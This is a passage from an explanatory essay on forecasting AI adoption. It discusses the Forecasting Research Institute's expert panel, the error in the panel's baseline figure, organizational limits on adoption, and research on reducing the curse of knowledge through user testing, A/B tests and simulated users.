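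The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, collects forecasts rather than attitudes, roughly once a month. The forecasts come with dates and rules for checking them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also had 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these people had been unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, so they were probably better informed than ordinary users of AI. Everyone received a fee, with prizes for accuracy, so panelists had less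 reason to exaggerate than a company announcing a product.

For one question, experts forecast the percentage of US work hours that people would spend with help from generative AI. They gave a central forecast, a low figure that they thought the result had a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-four chance of exceeding.

| Date | Median expert's central forecast | Middle half of experts' central forecasts | Median low and high forecasts |
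|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4% | 3%–5.1% | 2.5%–6% |
| End of 2027 | 8% | 5%–15% | 5%–14% |
| End of 2030 | 18% | 9%–30% | 9%–28% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers. The public's median for 2030 was only 10%, little more than half the experts' figure.

The forecast for 2025 can now be checked. The closest measurement in the table of survey results is 5.2%, for January and February 2026, so the median expert's forecast was about 1.2 points too low. Roughly three-quarters of the experts gave a central forecast below 5.2%. The error is small, and the result is well within the range between the typical expert's low and high forecasts.

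It is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. According to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database, workers report how many days in the past week they used AI and choose a range for their daily time using it. Someone who answers "1 to 4 hours" for all five workdays could have used AI for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours. The researchers therefore estimate the lowest and highest possible share of all work hours spent using AI, and the panel's rules specify the midpoint.

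### The wrong starting point

Panelists also began from a figure that was too low. The question described a study that estimated AI's share of work hours at between 1.3% and 5.4%, and gave the average of that range as 2.0% when it is 3.35%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study. A later revision moved the range to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and they now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the starting point. The FRED Blog's series also begins at 4.1%.

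Someone who believed the 2% figure and forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected use to double. Measured from the corrected figure of 4.1%, that forecast means no growth, while actual use grew by about a quarter. The experts therefore overestimated growth even though the level they forecast was too low.

Nobody knows what the panelists would have forecast from the right starting point. If they had still expected use to double, they would have said about 8%, which is much too high, while adding the same two points would have given about 6%, which is closer but still too high. Some panelists certainly used the wrong figure in their reasoning. One compared current use of 2% with research that AI could speed up about half of all work tasks, and concluded that "explosive growth" lay ahead.

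The correction also makes the 2030 forecast of 18% less dramatic, since that is nine times the figure the panelists saw but a little over four times the corrected one. Extending the growth since late 2024 in a straight line gives a rough check on the forecasts. If the line is drawn to the May 2026 reading of 6.3%, use reaches between 8% and 9% by the end of 2027, about what the experts expected, and 12% or 13% by the end of 2030. If it is drawn to the August reading of 5.3%, use reaches about 6% and 8% by those dates. Both results for 2030 are nearer the public's 10% than the experts' 18%, but use of a new technology often speeds up, and a single quarter's reading changes the projection considerably.

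Work hours may also become a worse measure as AI improves. One panelist asked how to count a five-hour legal brief that AI helps someone finish in 30 minutes. The survey counts the time people spend actively using AI, so it would presumably record 30 minutes. If agents take over whole tasks while their users do something else, AI could do much more of the country's work with little change in the figure.

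Murphy and colleagues also had to reword a result about general AI progress. They had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but the question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes. An expert could answer 23% and still be certain that most panelists would not choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the forecasts of work hours, where the question asked for the quantity itself.

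### Daily companionship and differences between the groups

In the panel's other forecast of everyday use, the median expert expected 15% of US adults to use AI for companionship at least once a day by the end of 2030, and 30% by 2040. The starting point was a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a US survey organization, in which 6% of adults reported daily use and 16% said they had ever used AI this way. The forecast therefore implies that the share of adults using AI for companionship daily in 2030 will be nearly as large as the share who had ever tried it by July 2025.

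None of the companionship forecasts is due before January 2028, and the result will depend partly on wording. AP-NORC let people decide what counted as companionship, while the panel's rules refer to companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bad day might answer no to AP-NORC's question but yes to one that follows the panel's rules, so the measured share could rise without any change in behavior.

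Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts across their questions, and few were statistically significant. If working with AI raised forecasts, employees of AI companies should have expected much more use than economists did. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting records rather than their knowledge of AI, also gave about the same figures for work hours as the experts. This suggests that the experts' higher forecasts didn't depend on inside knowledge. But the superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public, and may have read enough to think like experts.

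The comparison could still miss the people most at risk of the curse. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. Heads of AI companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel expects, though they also have a financial interest in making such predictions.

The public's lower forecasts aren't conclusive either, because its members on the panel were predicting what the whole country would do, not reporting their own plans. A carpenter who has no use for AI may forecast low adoption by assuming that other people's work is like carpentry, which is also projection.

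For comparison, the panel predicted in the spring of 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, except on a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

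Panelists expected the use of AI at work to grow faster than it did, and soon afterward they were surprised by how fast AI improved. A forecaster who foresaw the improvement and assumed use would keep pace would have overestimated adoption even more.

### The pace of organizations

AI use can grow more slowly than AI's abilities if something else limits it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the slow pace at which people and organizations change will limit the speed of AI's effects on society more than the pace of technical progress will. Narayanan also co-wrote the panel's report.

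Kapoor and colleagues use a chart with two scales, how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want to protect existing jobs and institutions tend to do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but "normal" in their sense.

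Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They think the analysis should start with this delay and then ask whether testing could become faster.

Experts can misjudge adoption for reasons other than the curse of knowledge. A hospital clerk may know exactly what AI can do and want to use it for patients' letters, but have to wait for the hospital's lawyers to approve it. An AI researcher who forecasts that clerks will use it this year has judged the clerk correctly. The forecast is wrong because the researcher knows too little about hospitals to account for the legal approval.

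Bick and colleagues found patterns that fit this argument when they compared actual use with "exposure scores", researchers' ratings of how much AI could affect each occupation or task. The scores explained 5% to 53% of the differences in use between occupations and 7% to 44% of those between tasks, depending on which scores they used. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores suggested. Bick and colleagues think that compliance and data privacy rules and modest technical skills may limit their use. People in some low-scoring occupations used AI more than expected, and these jobs tended to give workers a lot of freedom in how they worked. Worries about liability for mistakes may also limit use in care and safety work.

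These are explanations after the fact, and the survey didn't record which workers had permission to use AI. Organizations alone also don't easily explain why, in the survey, workers with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, or why those whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make the initial effort to learn AI where the benefit is clear, then apply what they learned to other tasks. If so, workers should keep using AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if employers' rules stay the same.

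Adoption has not been slow by historical standards. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. But workers can try AI in a browser, without a new machine and before their employer has a policy. Changing how a department divides its work takes longer, which may be why many workers use AI for only a small share of their hours.

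Experts on the panel knew about such obstacles. When Murphy and colleagues asked what would hold adoption back, panelists cited unreliable models, regulation, cost, poor data and the difficulty of redesigning workflows, sometimes with staff who fear that AI will replace them. At the end of 2030, the institute plans to ask its panelists which of these made adoption slower than people expected in 2025. By then the panelists will know how much people use AI, and hindsight bias may make whichever obstacle they choose seem to have been obvious from the start.

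## What reduces the error

To predict other people's behavior better, experts can try to think about them differently or get new information about them. Hinds's phone experts tried recalling how they had learned and reading a list of beginners' problems, but neither improved their predictions. Other researchers have tested warnings, instructions to take the other person's view, and pressure to justify a judgment, and these mostly didn't help either.

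### Asking experts to think differently

The easiest remedy is to tell people about the bias. Pohl and Hell tried this with hindsight bias in *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996) and found that it didn't help. Blank, Musch and Pohl reviewed thirty years of research in *Hindsight Bias* (2007) and concluded that warnings had "only limited success", or had worked only in rather artificial tests with trivia questions. Warnings have worked better with marketing managers, who were predicting tastes.

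An instruction to consider what the other person knows is more specific than a warning. *Lifting the Curse of Knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier tests of such instructions, using the sarcastic phone messages from Epley and colleagues' research. In those tests, which the same researchers published in full in 2020, more than 200 employees of a Dutch bank read emails that a man named Tom sent to his colleague June. One called a restaurant "marvelous, just marvelous". The employees knew whether Tom had enjoyed the meal, but June did not. They rated how June would take the email, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic).

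About half the employees first practiced seeing things from June's side by choosing what she would prefer, such as a skydiving workshop or a visit to a brewery. The practice made no difference. Employees who had practiced gave ratings about 1.0 point higher after a bad experience than after a good one, compared with about 0.9 points for the rest.

In a second experiment, 53 students were asked after each voicemail what Tom's friend expected and what the friend knew about the event, and they saw the right answer if they were wrong. They got about 93% right, yet their ratings differed by 1.1 points between bad and good events, compared with 0.9 among students who weren't asked these questions. They could say correctly that the friend didn't know how the dance class had gone, and a moment later expect the friend to hear Tom's sarcasm. So a designer who agrees that beginners don't know the word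 "reconcile" may still write instructions as if they did.

Accountability, meaning having to justify a judgment to someone else, makes people try harder. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, predicted that this would reduce biases caused by too little effort, but not those caused by the information people hold. To test this, Kennedy compared the curse of knowledge with recency, the tendency to give the latest evidence too much weight. Accountability eliminated recency in MBA students, while professional auditors didn't show recency even without accountability. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

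Kennedy's participants had to give reasons for their judgments, although Tullis and Feder describe the research as a test of rewards and punishments. It therefore provides little evidence about whether bonuses reduce the error, but the traders in the 1989 market experiment were paid for accuracy and remained biased.

In a later experiment on audit judgment, the curse of knowledge disappeared when people had to explain why a particular outcome might not occur. Blank and colleagues also found that imagining other outcomes sometimes reduces the error when warnings don't, although a large reduction usually takes a lot of effort. Explaining why an outcome might not occur may work because it gives people something to do with their knowledge besides ignoring it. The exercise suits questions with a known outcome, such as whether a company went bankrupt, but a designer has to suspect that a button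 is a problem before explaining how someone might misread it.

Experience may help when it closely matches the task. Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, gave auditors at a large firm's Sydney office a task in evaluating a company's internal controls and found that relevant audit experience reduced the bias. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the auditors who stayed in that kind of work may have had better judgment to begin with. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hinds's findings on salespeople, who had plenty of experience with phones and customers. One possible reason for the difference is that auditors have more chances to learn where a judgment went wrong.

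Longer training can reduce projection. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, randomly assigned 277 people to watch a 30-minute video about three biases, play an educational game for about an hour with personal feedback, watch someone else's game live, or take a five-minute break. Watching the game reduced projection more than just taking the tests twice did. But the study measured projection by how far people moved away from their own view, which doesn't necessarily bring them closer to a customer's.

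### Asking instead of imagining

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. In a survey of 336 people, about 68% predicted that it would. In the first 24 experiments, participants judged emotions from faces, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted which films, jokes and activities someone would like. Imagining the other person's perspective did not consistently improve their accuracy, and in the nine experiments on preferences and opinions, it slightly increased the average error (d = 0.16).

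The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent that time asking their partner about either half or all of the statements.

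| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking partners for their opinions on everything cut the average error in predicting their answers from 1.46 points to 0.88, while imagining their perspective raised it to 1.71. Even the best group predicted fewer than half the answers exactly, because the partners had discussed their opinions without giving numbers.

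The people who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues had expected this because they used statements whose answers were unrelated to one another. Likewise, a product team that talks to customers about bill reminders may learn nothing about their views on encryption. The table's last column shows that predictors who had imagined their partner's day were as confident as those who had asked, so a team can't tell from its own confidence whether it needs to talk to customers.

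The experiment also gives a reason not to reduce projection for its own sake. People who had asked about every statement made predictions that correlated more strongly with their own opinions than the control group's did (0.53 against 0.35). Their predictions were also more accurate, presumably because they had learned how much they and their partners agreed.

Asking people works best for learning opinions they already hold. It is less reliable for predicting what they will do. The hotel guests, for example, overestimated their use of most amenities.

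Feedback also gives forecasters information, because it shows them what the other person thought. Damen and colleagues returned to Tom's voicemails with 142 students, who judged each friend's reaction twice. In between, one group learned how accurate their first judgment was, another read what the friend did next, such as looking for her dancing shoes, and a control group read something irrelevant. The friends always took Tom to be sincere, so the right answer was 1 on a scale of 1 to 7.

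| Information between judgments | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Friend's reaction | 3.93 | 1.58 |
| Accuracy of the first judgment | 2.67 | 1.89 |

The second judgments aren't surprising, because the students had just seen the answer. The first judgments show that students carried something over from earlier stories to new ones, but it may have been only a rule. As Damen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who noticed that the answer was always "sincere" could do well without understanding the friends any better. Feedback helped much less when students guessed earnings forecasts in 1989, because their guesses were too high for some companies and too low for others. A product team moving from one product to the next is probably in a similar position.

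### Watching new users

A usability test gives designers evidence they can't get by imagining users or interviewing them. The company recruits people who resemble the intended users and have never seen the product, then gives them a realistic task, such as using the budgeting app to find out how much they spent on food last month. A moderator watches without helping, often asks them to think aloud, and records where they hesitate, what they try and whether they finish.

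Watching ordinary users try a product replaces the cues about difficulty that experts lose. A designer who sees three people in a row tap the wrong button knows that step is hard, even if the designer can do it in a second.

A small test can find common problems but will miss rare ones. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n testers runs into it is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

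With five testers, a company has an 83% chance of seeing a problem that affects 30% of users, but only a 23% chance of seeing one that affects 5%. Five testers are also far too few to measure how common a problem is. Even if a third of the public couldn't finish a task, five people chosen at random would all finish it about 13% of the time.

The test is even weaker evidence of long-term adoption. Testers keep going because someone has paid them and is sitting beside them, whereas a customer at home can close the app. The session ends after an hour or so, before testers have to decide whether to open the app again next week. The company also chooses the task, and testers may not care what they spent on food. The company needs new people for each round, because those who have already tried the app are no longer new users.

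Designers who run their own usability tests can spoil them by giving hints. A hint such as "try the menu" hardly seems like help to someone who knows where the button is, but it may remove the difficulty the test was meant to find.

### Releasing the product to some people first

A limited release measures behavior directly. Suppose the company offers the budgeting app to 2,000 randomly chosen customers of a bank. In the first week 800 open it, and six months later 300 still use it. Adoption at six months is 15%, and with a sample this large, chance would move that figure by only about two points either way. A forecast based on the 40% who opened the app in the first week would have been far too high.

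The result applies only to people like those who received the offer. If the company had taken 2,000 volunteers from a waiting list, it would have measured adoption among enthusiasts. OpenAI had this problem with its early testers, whom it chose from people it already trusted.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one version of a product or another, so any difference in behavior beyond what chance would produce must come from the version. This holds even if the designers can't explain the difference.

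Randomized tests need many users. If 20% of 10,000 people stay with the old version and 21% of another 10,000 stay with the new one, the true difference could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about two percentage points. With 40,000 people in each group, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. These tests include only people who have already come to the product, so they can't show how many others would adopt either version.

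Reading complaints can reveal a small group with strong feelings that averages hide. Suppose OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for 10,000 randomly chosen users and compared them with 10,000 who kept it. If one user in a thousand was deeply attached to the model, the test would have included about ten of them in the group that lost it. Even if all ten had left, the totals would not have shown it, because departures from two groups of that size differ by dozens through chance.

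Short tests can also mislead because people's reactions change as they get used to a product. People may click on a new feature because it is new and then forget it, so a two-week test would overrate it. They may also dislike a new layout until they have learned it, like the beginners who underestimated how fast they would improve, so the same test would underrate the layout. A six-month test avoids both errors, but an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

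Products whose value depends on other people are the hardest to test. A budget-sharing feature for couples, for example, is useless unless both partners have it. If full release would keep an extra 10% of users, a test that gives the feature to a random tenth of individuals will show a gain of only about 1%, because nine out of ten of their partners won't have it. The company can fix this by assigning couples together. For a product that spreads through a whole workplace or city, it would have to assign entire workplaces or cities, which leaves far fewer groups to compare. A small private trial of ChatGPT could not have reproduced the way screenshots spread it across Twitter.

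### Simulated users

Companies can also ask a language model to play the user. They describe a person, such as a 58-year-old bus driver who has never used a budgeting app, and have the model answer survey questions or work through the screens as that person would. Simulating a thousand users this way costs less than recruiting a few real ones, and the results are available the same afternoon.

The model has learned what "reconcile" means. To simulate the bus driver, who hasn't, it has to predict which words would confuse the driver, and people in the trivia experiments did that kind of task imperfectly. A simulated novice's mistake is therefore only a prediction about how real novices would behave. The prediction may be good, since models learn from a lot of text by confused beginners, but the company has to check it as it would a designer's.

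Simulated students can be checked for calibration, meaning whether their average score matches that of real students, and for resolution, meaning whether they find the same questions hard. Real students knew the answers to 44% of Tullis and Feder's trivia questions on average. If simulated students scored 70% but found the same questions hard, they would be too knowledgeable, but a company could correct for this by lowering every score. Simulated students who missed questions at random could match the 44% average and still be useless for finding the hard questions. A fair check would need questions whose results the model could not have seen in training.

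Simulated shoppers need a similar test. The company could use the model to predict the results of its unpublished A/B tests, then compare those predictions with the staff's and with the simplest guess, that the change made no difference. Success with familiar products would not guarantee success with a new kind of product, for which the model has no customer opinions to draw on and the company has the most reason to want a forecast. Until a simulation has passed such checks, its safest use is to find faults that don't depend on what anyone knows, such as a button that leads nowhere, before real testers spend time on them.

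### Matching the remedy to the mistake

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Projection of tastes, in some cases | What users know and find hard |
| Explaining why another outcome was possible | Beliefs about what others could have known | Which steps are hard |
| Asking users | Beliefs about their knowledge and tastes | Whether they will do what they say |
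| Usability test | Beliefs about knowledge and difficulty | Whether they want the product and will return |
| Limited release | The adoption forecast | Why people stay or leave |
| Randomized product test | Beliefs about which version people use more | Adoption by people who have not tried it |
| Simulated users | Nothing reliably, until checked against real people | How they differ from real users |

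Correcting one belief doesn't always improve the forecast. The jaded engineer's two errors canceled out, so a usability test would have made the adoption forecast worse by correcting only one of them. The test would still have been worth running, because it would have shown which screens to fix. The company would have needed a limited release to forecast adoption.
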